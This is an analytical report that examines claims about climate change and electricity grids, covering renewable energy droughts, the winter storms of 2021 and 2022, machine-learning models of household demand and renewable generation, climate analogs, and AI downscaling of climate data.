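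A hypothetical region illustrates how these effects combine on a hot afternoon. It has 6,000 megawatts of gas plants, 2,000 megawatts of solar panels and lines that can import 1,500 megawatts. Each degree of warming adds 300 megawatts of demand, so three degrees add 900. The gas plants lose about 125 megawatts, the lines 60 and the solar panels 20. Demand accounts for more than four-fifths of the extra shortage, so a good estimate of how people use electricity in extreme heat would help this planner more than a perfect projection of sunshine.

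### Renewable energy droughts

A renewable energy drought is a period when wind and solar farms both produce very little. Operators now usually cover the gap with gas or hydropower. Where gas plants have closed, they need storage or imports instead, so planners want to know whether warming will make these droughts worse.

In *Intensifying Renewable Energy Droughts in the Western U.S. Amid Evolving Infrastructure*, Bracken, Voisin and colleagues studied 18 balancing authorities, which keep electricity supply and demand equal in their areas. They used a chain of models to estimate how many wind and solar farms each area would have every five years until 2050, and where they would be built. They then calculated what each fleet would generate in the weather of 1980 to 2019, and repeated the calculation with warming from a very high emissions scenario added to the same 40 years of weather. This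 design separates the effect of climate (the same fleet in both runs) from the effect of construction (different fleets in the same weather).

The researchers counted a day as a drought if wind and solar output were each below the level they exceed on 90% of days. A drought's severity was the total shortfall below those levels, in megawatt-hours. Severity rose several-fold in every area, mainly because of new construction. The researchers give the increase as 5 to over 200 times in some areas in their discussion, but as "as much as 200%" in their conclusions, which would mean only a tripling. The first range fits the growth in capacity better. In one Utah-based utility's area, for example, solar capacity grows from 1.3 to 65.8 gigawatts.

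This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the thresholds rise with the fleet. Suppose the threshold is 100 megawatt-hours a day and a fleet produces 60 on a drought day, a shortfall of 40. If the fleet triples, the threshold rises to 300 and drought-day output to 180, so the shortfall grows to 120. Severity has tripled, but so has the region's renewable output on the drought day. Whether customers are worse off depends on how much demand has grown and which other plants have closed.

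Warming by itself did little to average severity, with no detectable change in 96% of the 108 combinations of area and future fleet. The researchers did find that severity varied more, and concluded that planners would need sturdier storage and transmission. That finding is weaker than it appears, because they compared the spread for each future fleet with the spread for the 2020 fleet, and a bigger fleet will produce bigger differences in megawatt-hours even if warming affects each turbine and panel in the same way.

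Droughts that affect several areas on the same day are especially difficult because neighbours then have no power to spare. Warming made them less common in summer and winter and more common in spring and autumn. It also increased the number that covered four or five areas in autumn, when western hydropower is usually lowest. New wind and solar farms more than offset that increase, and with warming and the new farms combined, the number of shared droughts fell or stayed the same in every season.

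The study cannot show whether droughts will become longer or more frequent, because it replays past weather in its original order. A calm week in 1995 stays calm in the warmed version. A 2024 study of Europe by Kapica and colleagues, which Bracken and colleagues discuss, used eight climate models that can generate new sequences of weather. The change in drought frequency differed widely between places and models. For now, planners have better evidence on how a particular fleet would perform during known calm spells than on how often calm spells will occur in the future.

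### Are renewables more vulnerable than fossil fuel plants?

The first key message from the scientists at United Nations University, given without a citation, is that renewable energy is "more susceptible to adverse climate conditions" than fossil fuel generation. Two American winter storms offer a test of this claim because officials later investigated which plants had failed and why.

In February 2021, a cold front reached Texas and neighbouring states, and operators cut off customers to stop the Texas grid from collapsing. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), more than 4.5 million people in the state lost power and at least 210 died. In December 2022, a storm disabled power plants across much of the eastern half of the country. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) puts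 the largest simultaneous loss at 90,500 megawatts, or 13% of the resources expected that winter.

The table shows which kinds of power plant were affected. The unit shares for 2022 come from NAES's *FERC, NERC Release Final Report on Lessons from Winter Storm Elliott*, and the capacity shares come from Utility Dive's account of the investigators' findings.

| Type of plant | Share of affected units, 2021 | Share of affected units, 2022 | Share of lost capacity, 2022 |
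|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 58% | 47% | 63% |
| Coal | 6% | 12% | 23% |
| Wind | 27% | 21% | 4% |
| Solar | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Nuclear | under 1% | 0.4% | 1% |

Fossil fuel plants account for most of the failures by either measure. These shares depend partly on how common each type of plant is, so they are not failure rates. Gas plants made up a little over 40% of US generating capacity in 2022, so their 63% of the lost capacity was probably more than their share of the fleet. The number of units overstates the loss from wind, partly because a small wind farm counts as much as a large power station.

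Gas plants did badly partly because the cold disrupted their fuel supply. In 2021, wells and processing plants froze, and gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half. Operators then made the shortage worse by cutting power to gas facilities that nobody had listed as critical. Fuel problems caused 31% of the outages and freezing equipment caused 44%. Many plants were poorly prepared, and 81% of the freeze-related failures happened at temperatures above the unit's supposed design minimum. The figure for 2022 was nearly 80%, according to FERC.

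Wind also fell short in Texas. The grid operator had expected 7,070 megawatts of wind power at the winter peak but got an average of 3,100 during the three worst days, because some turbines iced up and the wind was weak. That gap of about 4,000 megawatts was small compared with the total outage, which averaged 34,000 megawatts across all types of generation for more than two of those days.

Outage counts don't include a wind farm that produces nothing on a calm day, because it has not broken down. PJM's capacity credits are a better measure because they account for both breakdowns and a lack of wind or sun. Combined-cycle gas plants receive much higher credits than onshore wind and solar panels, so the key message is true per megawatt installed in that region. Unlike wind farms, coal plants can also store weeks of fuel on site.

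The message is less convincing as a claim about climate change. The winter storms were cold events, and warming should make most cold spells milder. In hot, dry weather, wind turbines and solar panels have an advantage because they need no cooling water, and heatwaves are usually sunny. Clarke and colleagues expect a grid with fewer thermal plants to lose less capacity in heat and drought. They add that wind and solar farms are spread over large areas, so one storm is less likely to disable them all. Hydropower is the renewable source most clearly exposed to climate change, and in a drought, nuclear or coal plants downstream may lack the same water.

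A regulator who took the key message at face value might keep gas plants as insurance against the weather without checking whether their pipelines and instruments can withstand the cold. Investigators had recommended better winter protection after a similar freeze in 2011, ten years before the Texas disaster, and acting on that advice did not require a climate projection.

### Is there a feedback loop?

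The UN University scientists infer their feedback loop, in which renewables become less reliable as the climate warms, from the fact that renewable output is intermittent. But a source's output can vary a great deal from day to day without varying more as the world warms. The university's press release also describes renewables as becoming "less predictable", which is a different claim because intermittent output can still be predictable. For example, solar power is unavailable after sunset, but operators can predict sunset to the minute.

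Clarke and colleagues reach a different conclusion from the UN University scientists. They have high confidence that climate change will not affect wind and solar resources enough to compromise their ability to reduce emissions, and they expect the worldwide effect on hydropower to be small. In 2025, Bokhari and colleagues reported a small increase in US hydropower and Bracken and colleagues reported stable averages, which is consistent with that conclusion. Kumler and colleagues, like the UN University scientists, call renewable energy vulnerable to a changing climate, but the average changes they report for wind and sunlight are mostly a few percent in either direction.

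A rough calculation shows how weak the loop would be even if the scientists were right about reliability. Suppose wind and solar farms produce 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, about a third of the world's current electricity, and one more degree of warming cuts that by 10%. This is much more than the studies suggest. If coal plants replaced all the lost electricity, they would emit about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 50 billion tonnes in 50 years. By the IPCC's central estimate, a trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. The extra warming would be

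$$\frac{50}{1000}\times0.45\approx0.02\ \text{°C}$$

One degree of warming would thus lead to another fiftieth of a degree, which is too little to drive a spiral.

The loop is more plausible locally. In a country that gets most of its electricity from hydropower, several dry years in a row can lead the grid operator to burn more gas, coal or diesel, and may make investors hesitate to fund new dams. Air conditioning could also increase fossil fuel use wherever fossil fuel plants meet peak summer demand. The projected 7 to 17% rise in global energy use is larger than most of the projected changes in wind and sunshine, so warming is more likely to slow decarbonisation by increasing demand than by reducing renewable supply.

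## Machine-learning models that turn weather into demand and generation

The UN University scientists want planners to use domain-informed AI to estimate future electricity demand and renewable output. Most of their evidence comes from studies that Renee Obringer, the brief's lead author, has published with colleagues since 2019. These studies cover household demand in American cities and renewable generation in four states and Puerto Rico.

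### What counts as domain-informed AI

In the brief, United Nations University describes domain-informed AI as "a class of algorithms that are more transparent in terms of training" and tailored to one application area, such as energy. This description sets no threshold for transparency, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether a particular model qualifies. *Harnessing the Power of AI for Climate Change Impact Assessment* (Obringer, Kumar and Madani, 2024), an earlier report from the same institute, defines the term more exactly as machine learning in which experts use their knowledge of a system to choose the input variables and frame the model. This is meant to keep out relations that have no physical basis. For example, if a computer searches thousands of unrelated data series for ones that track four years of electricity use, some will fit by chance and then fail in the fifth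 year.

An expert may contribute quite little to a model. Obringer and her co-authors listed mostly weather variables and let an algorithm decide which to keep. PJM's forecasters also use their knowledge of the grid to choose inputs, so they already routinely do part of what the UN University scientists want to make compulsory.

Physics-informed neural networks sound similar but work differently. A neural network is a formula made of many layers of simple calculations, and in the physics-informed kind the engineer adds a penalty to the training:

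$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i;\theta)\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}r(x_j;\theta)^2$$

Here *r* is the amount by which the network's output violates a known equation, such as the heat balance of a power line, and *λ* sets the weight given to that violation. In a stricter variant presented by EPRI, engineers build the physical law or operating limit into a layer of the network. In Obringer's models, experts choose temperature as an input, and the models learn its effect from data alone, without such equations.

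Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, are even less like the models that turn weather into demand and generation. They have billions of parameters or more, and developers train them to predict the next piece of a text. An analyst could ask one to write the code for a demand model, but that model would still need its own data and its own test.

The UN University scientists say that tailored methods "will often perform better" than general-purpose ones. This is plausible for their studies, which have a few dozen monthly observations per city and season, far too few to train a large neural network from scratch. The claim is less obviously true for a utility with hourly readings from a million meters. In their 2024 report, Obringer and colleagues themselves recommend deep learning when a user needs high accuracy and little or no explanation.

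### From utility records to a projection

The method starts with collecting data. For *Urban water and electricity demand data for understanding climate change impacts*, Obringer, Nateghi and colleagues (2024) assembled monthly household water and electricity use for 2007 to 2018. The United States has no national database of water use by utility, so they sent public-records requests to 84 large cities and ended up with usable data for 46. Dallas, Fort Worth and Houston dropped out because the federal electricity data did not cover them.

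The electricity figures describe whole utilities, which often serve much more than one city. The 46 cities have only 38 suppliers. Pacific Gas & Electric supplies both San Francisco and Stockton, so the two cities have the same record of use per person, although Stockton's summers are far hotter. For San Francisco, the model therefore relates the weather in a cool coastal city to electricity use across much of northern California.

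Next, the researchers remove trends caused by technology, income and population. Analysts usually do this by comparing each year's average use with the average for the whole period. If use in 2012 was 4% above that average, they divide each month's use in 2012 by 1.04. This removes the effect of, say, more efficient fridges, but also part of the effect of an unusually hot year, which the model is supposed to learn.

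An algorithm then ranks the weather variables by how much each one improves the predictions. The 46-city study began with 17 and kept four to six in each region. *Managing the water–electricity demand nexus in a warming climate* (Obringer, Kumar and Nateghi, 2020), an earlier study of six Midwestern cities, kept five: maximum temperature, dew point, relative humidity, wind speed and rainfall. A model with these five predicted demand better than one with only temperature and rainfall, especially at the extremes, though the gain was larger for water than for electricity. Daily maximums of humidity and wind speed would have improved the model further, but the researchers left them out because climate projections of them are hard to obtain.

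Finally, the researchers train the model on past weather, test it, and then run it on projected weather. The Midwestern study used output from five climate models, adjusted to a grid of roughly 50 kilometres. For each climate model, the researchers found the 30-year periods in which global warming passes 1.5, 2 and 3 °C above pre-industrial levels, and compared predicted demand in each period with predicted demand for 1971 to 2000.

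### Decision trees and ensembles

Obringer's demand studies use an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions and gives every case in a group the same prediction. Take six invented summer months:

| Average daily high (°C) | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per person (kWh) | 200 | 210 | 220 | 270 | 300 | 330 |

The computer fits a tree with one split by trying every possible threshold and keeping the one that gives the smallest total squared error, which here is 29 °C. The tree predicts 210 kWh for months below 29 °C and 300 kWh for months above it, the averages of the two groups. Its squared errors add up to 2,000, compared with 14,150 for always predicting the overall average of 255 kWh.

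A second tree then learns the errors of the first, which are −10, 0, 10, −30, 0 and 30. Its best threshold is 33 °C, and its correction is to subtract 6 below that and add 30 above it. The two trees together predict 204, 294 or 330 kWh, and the squared errors fall to 920. Adding trees in this way is called boosting, and the full formula is

$$\hat{y}(x)=\bar{y}+\nu\sum_{m=1}^{M}h_m(x)$$

where *ȳ* is the average, *h_m* is the correction from tree *m*, and *ν* is a fraction such as 0.1 that stops any single tree from fitting noise. (The example used *ν* = 1.) Obringer and her co-authors use a version that predicts electricity and water use at the same time and favours trees that explain why the two rise and fall together.

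The example also shows a weakness of tree models in a warming climate. For a month at 38 °C, the two trees predict 330 kWh, the same as for 34 °C, because both temperatures fall in the top group. Demand rises by 15 kWh per degree in the last few months of data, which would suggest 390 kWh. Adding more trees does not help, since each predicts a constant value beyond the hottest month in the training data. A straight-line formula would continue the rise, which may also be wrong, but underestimating demand is the greater risk for a planner who has to prevent blackouts.

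A large ensemble is also hard to follow. The two trees above can be checked by hand, but the sum of a thousand cannot. Analysts summarise a large ensemble by ranking its inputs, and the ranking can change with the design of the study. *Integrated analysis of the urban water-electricity demand nexus* (Obringer, Kumar and Nateghi, 2019) found that the El Niño index, which measures a recurring climate pattern centred on the Pacific Ocean, explained most of the shared movement in water and electricity use. A year later, the same three researchers modelled the same six cities with the seasons separated, and the index was not on the final list of inputs.

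### How accurate the models are

The researchers test their models by cross-validation. They divide the months at random into five groups, train the model on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every group. A city's summer model uses 48 months of data, four from each of 12 years.

This test shows how well a model fills gaps in a record. When the model predicts July 2012, its training data probably include June or August of that year, and nearly always include other Julys that were about as hot. A tougher test would train it on the cooler summers and have it predict the hottest ones, or train it on the first six years and have it predict the last six, as Luke and colleagues did with river floods.

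Obringer, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Contemporary climate analogs project north–south polarization of urban water-energy nexus*, report a median error of 0.12 for electricity and 0.15 for water across the 46 cities. They use the normalised root mean squared error:

$$\text{NRMSE}=\frac{1}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

An error of 0.12 is therefore 12% of the gap between the highest and lowest months, which is less than 12% of demand. Comparing this error with that of a simple forecast helps show how good the models are, although Obringer and colleagues say in their 2024 report that the measure needs no comparison. The median model explained 70% of the variation in electricity use, so its typical error was √0.3, or 55%, of the normal spread between months. A forecast that always gave the city's average would then have scored about 0.12 / 0.55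 ≈ 0.22. The models cut that error by a little under half.

The share of variation that the models explained also differed between cities, ranging from 36% to 90% for electricity and from 31% to 84% for water. These are respectable results for models that use only weather, but a regulator would want to know the figure for a particular city before relying on the projection for that city.

### Six Midwestern cities

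The Midwestern study covered Chicago, Cleveland, Columbus, Indianapolis, Madison and Minneapolis. Its median projection after 2 °C of global warming is that households will use about 20% more electricity in summer, plus or minus 10 percentage points, and 7.5% more water. After 3 °C, the projected increase in electricity use is 30%. The median projection for winter is a decrease, because homes need less heating, but the range includes an increase.

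The 20% applies to homes, which buy somewhat under two-fifths of US electricity. If offices and factories used no more than before, total demand would rise by about 8%. Businesses also run air conditioners, so the total increase would probably be between 8% and 20%.

Winter results are weaker because most homes in the region burn gas for heat, so weather has little influence on their winter electricity use and the model has little to learn from. A switch to heat pumps would make winter electricity use depend more on the weather, but records from 2007 to 2018 cannot show how much more.

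### Climate analogs for 46 cities

For the national study, the researchers used climate analogs instead of climate-model output. A climate analog is a place whose present climate resembles the projected future climate of another place. The analog for New York City in 2080 under very high emissions is Jonesboro, Arkansas, so they fed Jonesboro's weather from 2007 to 2018 into the New York demand model.

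The matches come from work by Fitzpatrick and Dunn, who in 2019 published climate analogs for 540 North American cities. They described each climate with 12 numbers: the minimum temperature, maximum temperature and rainfall in each of the four seasons. They compared each city's future values from 27 climate models with present values elsewhere and chose the most similar place. They measured dissimilarity in sigmas, units based on how much the weather normally varies from year to year, and generally looked for matches within two sigmas, though some were as far off as eight.

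Even a town with one analyst and a laptop can look up its analog and download that place's weather records. Someone still has to run the climate models, but the town doesn't have to process their output. Residents may also find "like Arkansas" easier to grasp than a table of temperature changes.

On average, the 46 cities would use 7.7% more household electricity in summer and 6.8% less in winter. The largest changes are a 21.4% rise and a 19% fall. The average changes nearly cancel out over a year. If the four summer months account for 40% of a city's annual use and the four winter months for 33%, annual use would rise by less than 1%, ignoring any change in spring and autumn. Utilities would notice the wider gap between seasons more than the change in the annual total.

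Both sources of future weather have been applied to Chicago. The analog method projects a 12% rise in summer electricity use there. In their 2023 study, Obringer and colleagues note that this lies within the earlier estimate from climate models of 20%, plus or minus 15 points, and that the agreement increases their confidence in analogs. But the earlier estimate is for 2 °C of global warming, while the analog is for 2080 under very high emissions, when the world would be close to 4 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. In the Midwestern study, Chicago reached a 12% rise at 1.5 °C. After allowing for the different baselines, the climate-model method projects that rise with about one degree of further warming, and the analog method with about three. Some of the difference may arise because the predictions of tree ensembles level off beyond the range of their data, and a Chicago model has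 no data on months as hot as its analog's hottest.

In the national study, electricity use in Los Angeles in a summer month would rise 70%, from 5.4 million to 9.2 million megawatt-hours. Obringer and colleagues write in their 2024 report that generating the extra 3.8 million would require 14,000 more wind turbines. The projected change per person is at most 12%, and climate change accounts for no more than about 1 million of the extra megawatt-hours. Most of the rest comes from a scenario of rapid population growth.

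### Why Phoenix appears to need less electricity

The strangest results are in the South. Phoenix, where the average high in July is above 40 °C, would use about 15% less electricity in summer. Its analog is Esperanza, near the Gulf of California in Mexico, where summers are wetter and on average about 6 °C cooler than in Phoenix today. The demand model correctly predicts that people in Phoenix would use less air conditioning if they had Esperanza's weather.

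Different climate models give different analogs, so the researchers tried three of the alternatives:

| Stand-in for Phoenix in 2080 | Electricity | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Esperanza, Mexico | about −15% | about −15% |
| Nacozari de García, Mexico | −12.5% | −3.5% |
| Hermosillo, Mexico | −10.0% | −6.3% |
| Buckeye, Arizona | −1.8% | −4.5% |

All four show decreases, so the spread between them is a poor measure of the real uncertainty. Tampa has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its analog, Ciudad Mante in Mexico, gets more summer rain, and the model projects close to 10% less water use and slightly less electricity use.

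Obringer and colleagues link these results to novel climates, meaning future climates that no place has today. They cite research that identifies the Sonoran Desert and much of the Gulf coast as the parts of the country most likely to develop one. If they are right, the sensible conclusion is that Phoenix has no suitable analog and that the projected fall in demand is an artefact of using a bad one. Yet their report discusses what the contrast between North and South could mean for managing the grid, and it lists possible reductions in demand in some cities among its key findings. The title of the published version, *Contemporary climate analogs project strong regional differences*, also emphasizes the contrast.

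A planner in Phoenix could catch the mistake by adding the projected warming to the city's own weather record and running the model again. A simple rule would also help, such as rejecting any analog that is more than two sigmas away or has cooler summers than the city has now. The method is most likely to fail when the future climate is least like any present one, and in Phoenix those are also the conditions in which a blackout during a heatwave would be most dangerous.

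### Renewable generation in four states and Puerto Rico

In *Ensemble modeling of the climate-energy nexus for renewable energy generation*, Adul, Kumar and Obringer (2025) applied the same two steps to supply. They studied hydropower, solar and wind in California, New York, Florida and Georgia, using federal data. They compared six machine-learning techniques, a combination of them, and a baseline that always predicts the average. The combination predicted generation best, so they used it with climate projections.

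Under the highest-emissions scenario, California's total renewable generation in a summer month falls by 0.5%, or about 30,000 megawatt-hours, while New York's rises by 0.5%, or about 25,000 megawatt-hours. California's loss equals the output of a power station of about 42 megawatts running all month. Results varied by state, energy source and season. *Harnessing Machine Learning to Investigate Climate Change Impacts on Renewable Energy Systems* (Obringer, Adul and Kumar, 2025), a conference summary of the work, describes the changes as significant, but half a percent is far smaller than the usual difference in California's renewable generation between wet and dry years.

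The UN University scientists cite this paper as evidence that their models are accurate. It is further evidence against their feedback loop, because the projected changes are so small.

The other paper they cite for accuracy, by Vitti, Marchant and Obringer (2026), is about trade-offs between the predictability and the variability of solar power in Puerto Rico. Predictability and variability are separate properties. Suppose one solar farm's midday output is 60 megawatts all summer and 40 all winter, while another's switches at random between 44 and 56 from day to day. The first farm's output varies more, but an operator can predict it perfectly. The best forecast for the second is 50 megawatts, which is wrong by 6 every day.

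Both properties matter in Puerto Rico, an island that cannot import power from neighbours. Rooftop panels made up 20% of its generating capacity at the end of 2025, according to EIA's *Rooftop solar photovoltaic systems account for 20% of Puerto Rico's capacity mix* (2026). Solar output there can vary by over 10% from one year to the next, according to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Quantifying the Solar Energy Resource for Puerto Rico*. This variation is many times larger than the climate effects in California and New York, so a Puerto Rican planner needs many years of weather data whether or not the climate changes.

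The brief claims high accuracy for both short-term and long-term forecasts. Researchers can check a short-term forecast within days, but nobody can yet measure the accuracy of a projection for 2080. A model's success at reproducing past months is only indirect evidence that such a projection is accurate.

### The assumption that stays stationary

Planners who use these models still have to assume that the relation between weather and demand will last. In their 2024 report, Obringer and colleagues state this openly and call it a "critical assumption". In symbols, average future demand is

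$$E[y_{\text{future}}]=\int f(x)\,p_{\text{future}}(x)\,dx$$

where *p*_future(*x*) describes how often each kind of weather *x* will occur and *f*(*x*) is the demand that goes with it. An ordinary plan takes both from the past. The proposed method updates the first and keeps the second.

This is an improvement, because the weather is the part that climate models can project. RTE, the French grid operator, makes the same choice when it combines projected temperatures with past consumption. How safe the assumption is depends on what *f* describes. A solar panel will lose output in the heat in 2050 for the same physical reasons as today, although a state's fleet of panels will be newer and in different places. People's behavior is more likely to change. In a city where half the homes have air conditioning, many of the other households will buy it after a run of hot summers, so demand on a 35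 °C day will be higher than it ever was in the training data.

Climate analogs could help estimate the effect of adaptation, though the researchers did not use them for this. They applied Jonesboro's weather to New York but kept New York's habits and buildings. A planner could also look at electricity use in Jonesboro, where people have already adapted to the heat. The two estimates would give a rough range, although differences in income, prices and house sizes would make it less reliable.

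The studies also hold technology fixed to isolate the effect of climate. The researchers defend this as a way to show how much extra supply or saving a city will need. But a planner can't simply apply the resulting percentage to a future with different technology. Suppose a household uses 1,000 kWh in a summer month, 400 of it for cooling. If warming increases the electricity used for cooling by half, total use rises by 20%. If air conditioners become 30% more efficient, the household would use 880 kWh without the warming and 1,020 kWh with it, a rise of only 16%.

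### Monthly totals and peak hours

These models predict monthly totals, but power systems fail in particular hours. For example, a region might need 10,000 megawatts plus 300 for each degree above 20 °C. If every day in July reaches 30 °C, demand peaks at 13,000 megawatts. If 24 days reach 28 °C and a week-long heatwave reaches 37 °C, the average temperature and the monthly total are almost the same, but demand peaks at 15,100 megawatts. A monthly model would predict nearly the same demand for both Julys, and a planner who built for the first would be 2,100 megawatts short in the second.

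Obringer and colleagues state in their 2023 study that their projections are for an average summer month and leave out extreme events. A planner can't apply the same percentage to peak demand, because the peak is likely to grow faster than the total. The brief cites a review by Craig and colleagues that, according to Lee's summary in *Status of climate change projections on wind solar resources*, found strong evidence of this for the United States.

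The problem is similar on the supply side, where a state's monthly total shows neither calm weeks nor the location of wind farms. Qiu, Khorramfar and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change reshapes resource adequacy risks and optimal renewable energy siting*, used climate projections on a 12-kilometre grid to study systems that run on wind and solar power. They found that long-term shortages come from prolonged periods of low generation, and that these depend on exactly where developers build.

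These limits come from the monthly data rather than from machine learning itself. An analyst could train the same kind of ensemble on hourly data, and PJM already fits hourly models for each zone. The monthly versions cannot be used to set a reserve margin, but they could help a water utility with its annual budget or help a state estimate roughly how much more energy its households will need.

### Does it help to model water and electricity together?

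The UN University scientists write that models represent energy systems better when they include several connected systems. They cite the 2023 study of 46 cities for this, but the direct test is in the 2019 paper by Obringer and colleagues. After removing the normal seasonal pattern, Obringer's team predicted monthly water and electricity use in the six Midwestern cities with a joint model and with a separate model for each. The table shows the share of the remaining variation that each model explained.

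| City | Electricity, joint | Electricity, separate | Water, joint | Water, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Columbus | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Indianapolis | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Minneapolis | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cleveland | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Madison | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The joint model did better for electricity in all six cities. For water, it did better in three, equally well in one and worse in two. The average for electricity rose from 0.29 to 0.36, which reduces the typical error by about 5%, while the average for water stayed at 0.49. The researchers suggest that water and electricity use may be less closely linked in Cleveland and Madison, the two smallest cities, but six cities are too few to tell.

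So the claim holds for electricity in this one test, but the gain is modest. The test also gives little support to the UN University scientists' accompanying recommendation that regulators require models of the "structural vulnerabilities" between connected networks. The 2019 model predicts how much water and electricity households use in a month. It does not represent pipes, pumps or power lines, so it cannot show what happens to one network when another fails.

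Actual events provide better arguments for the recommendation. Phoenix encouraged residents to replace their lawns with desert plants to save water. Their neighbourhoods became hotter, and people used more electricity for cooling, which required more water at the power stations. In Texas in 2021, the blackouts disrupted both the water and gas supplies. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would need an up-to-date list of which pumping stations and gas compressors depend on which circuits. To compile one, it would mostly need to get the companies to share their records.

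## Turning global climate models into local weather with AI

To use a model of electricity demand or wind output for 2045, planners need hourly weather data for that year at each site. Climate models produce much coarser data. The UN University scientists propose using two kinds of AI tools to close this gap. Downscaling networks add local detail to a climate model's output, while climate emulators imitate the climate model itself, so that scientists need to run it less often.

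### What planners need and what climate modellers save

The UN University scientists cite *Overcoming the disconnect between energy system and climate modeling* (Craig, Wohland and colleagues, 2022) for the difficulty of downscaling. The paper lists the hourly data that planners want for estimating demand and generation: temperature, humidity, rainfall, runoff and evaporation, direct and diffuse sunlight, and wind speed and air density at several heights between 80 and 200 metres. Even the high-resolution runs in the latest international round of climate simulations typically provide data no more often than every three hours. Climate modellers also tend to focus on wind at 10 metres, because they can check it against surface measurements.

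Averages are particularly misleading for wind because the power in wind depends on the cube of its speed. Suppose the wind blows at 4 metres a second for half the day and 12 for the other half. The average speed is 8, and 8³ is 512, but the average of the cubes is (64 + 1,728) / 2 = 896. A planner who had only the daily average would underestimate the energy in the wind by 43% and miss the 12 hours when a wind farm produced very little.

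Craig and colleagues trace part of the gap to habit and training. Energy modellers often use less than ten years of weather, sometimes a single year, to keep their programs fast enough. Climate modellers prefer to draw conclusions from tens of simulations of 30 years or more. Climate modellers also usually evaluate temperature, wind and sunlight separately, but a planner needs to know how often cold, dark and still weather coincide. They can't simply pick out the worst weather for a planner to test, because an energy model may have hundreds of millions of decision variables, and it is hard to predict which weather will strain the modelled system most.

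Craig and colleagues propose saving the right variables every hour, making uncertainty analysis a standard part of energy modelling, and having climate and energy modellers examine the same simulations together. None of these remedies requires AI. The researchers expect hourly surface data to add little to what climate modellers already store, but concede that hourly output from today's coarse global models might be only modestly better than three-hourly output.

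### Regional models, statistics and bias correction

The most physically based way to add detail is to run a regional climate model, which simulates one part of the world on a fine grid and takes the weather at its edges from a global model. Halving the grid spacing makes four times as many columns of air, and the model usually needs time steps half as long, so the amount of computation rises about eightfold. Going from 100 kilometres to 4 multiplies the computation for the same area by roughly 25³, or 15,600. *Dynamical-generative downscaling of climate model ensembles* (Schneider, Anderson and Sha, 2025) calls this method the state of the art but says it takes too much computing for large sets of projections. Even high-resolution global models can have systematic biases and fail to reproduce observed trends, according to *A Generative Framework for Probabilistic, Spatiotemporally Coherent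 Downscaling of Climate Simulation*.

Statistical downscaling needs far less computing power. An analyst compares past coarse-resolution weather data with measurements at a site and applies the relationship to future projections. If a hilltop has had 1.4 times the average wind speed of its grid box, for instance, the analyst multiplies the projected wind speed by 1.4. This assumes that the ratio will stay the same. If the analyst treats each site separately, the results can also lose the correlation between sites, so that two neighbouring wind farms no longer fall calm on the same days. *Algorithmic Hallucinations of Near-Surface Winds* (2023) notes that standard statistical approaches often cannot reproduce the range of variation in space and time that climate impact studies need.

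Whichever method they use, analysts normally also correct bias, meaning a systematic difference between a model's version of the recent past and the observed one. A common technique is quantile delta mapping. For a future value *x*, the analyst finds its rank *q* among the model's future values, then looks up the values with the same rank in the observed past, *F_o*⁻¹(*q*), and in the model's past, *F_m*⁻¹(*q*). The corrected value is

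$$\hat{x}=x+F_o^{-1}(q)-F_m^{-1}(q)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat{x}=x\times\frac{F_o^{-1}(q)}{F_m^{-1}(q)}$$

The sum suits temperature, and the ratio suits quantities that cannot fall below zero, such as rainfall. Suppose one summer day in a hundred was hotter than 37 °C in past observations, but the model's simulation of the past puts that threshold at 34 °C and its projection for the future puts it at 36.5 °C. The corrected future threshold is 36.5 + 37 − 34 = 39.5 °C. The correction removes the model's 3 °C error and keeps its projected warming of 2.5 °C.

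Cruder methods can change how much warming a model projects. If a model's temperatures vary only two-thirds as much as real ones, an analyst might multiply every departure from the average by 1.5. That corrects the variation in the model's past temperatures, but it also turns 2 °C of projected warming into 3 °C.

Quantile delta mapping preserves the climate model's trend even when it is wrong. If the model projects 4 °C of warming for a region but the true warming will be 3 °C, the corrected data will still warm by 4 °C. Correcting each variable separately can also disturb the relationships between variables, and adjusting local values cannot move a storm track that the model puts in the wrong place.

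### How Sup3rCC adds detail

The best-documented AI example for electricity planning is Sup3rCC, a free dataset from NREL, the US energy laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It turns daily averages on a 100-kilometre grid into hourly weather on a 4-kilometre grid for the mainland United States, so each input value becomes 25 × 25 × 24 = 15,000 output values. The dataset includes temperature, humidity, sunlight, and wind at 10, 100 and 200 metres. This is most of what Craig and colleagues ask for, but the dataset provides only daily rainfall and omits runoff.

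The detail comes from generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. Buster (2025), in *Downscaled Earth System Model Data for Resilient Energy System Planning*, sets out the procedure. The developers take detailed historical weather *y* and average it to make a coarse version *x*. A generator *G* tries to recreate the detail from *x*, and a discriminator *D* estimates the probability that a detailed map is real. In its usual form, the generator's training minimises

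$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-G(x_i)\bigr)^2-\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log D\bigl(G(x_i)\bigr)$$

The squared error keeps the output close to the true weather, and the term with *D* penalises maps that the discriminator classifies as artificial. Squared error alone would produce blurred weather. For example, if the daily average does not show whether a windy front crossed a site in the morning or the evening, the guess with the smallest squared error is moderate wind all day. Real weather never follows that pattern when a front passes, so the discriminator learns to reject it.

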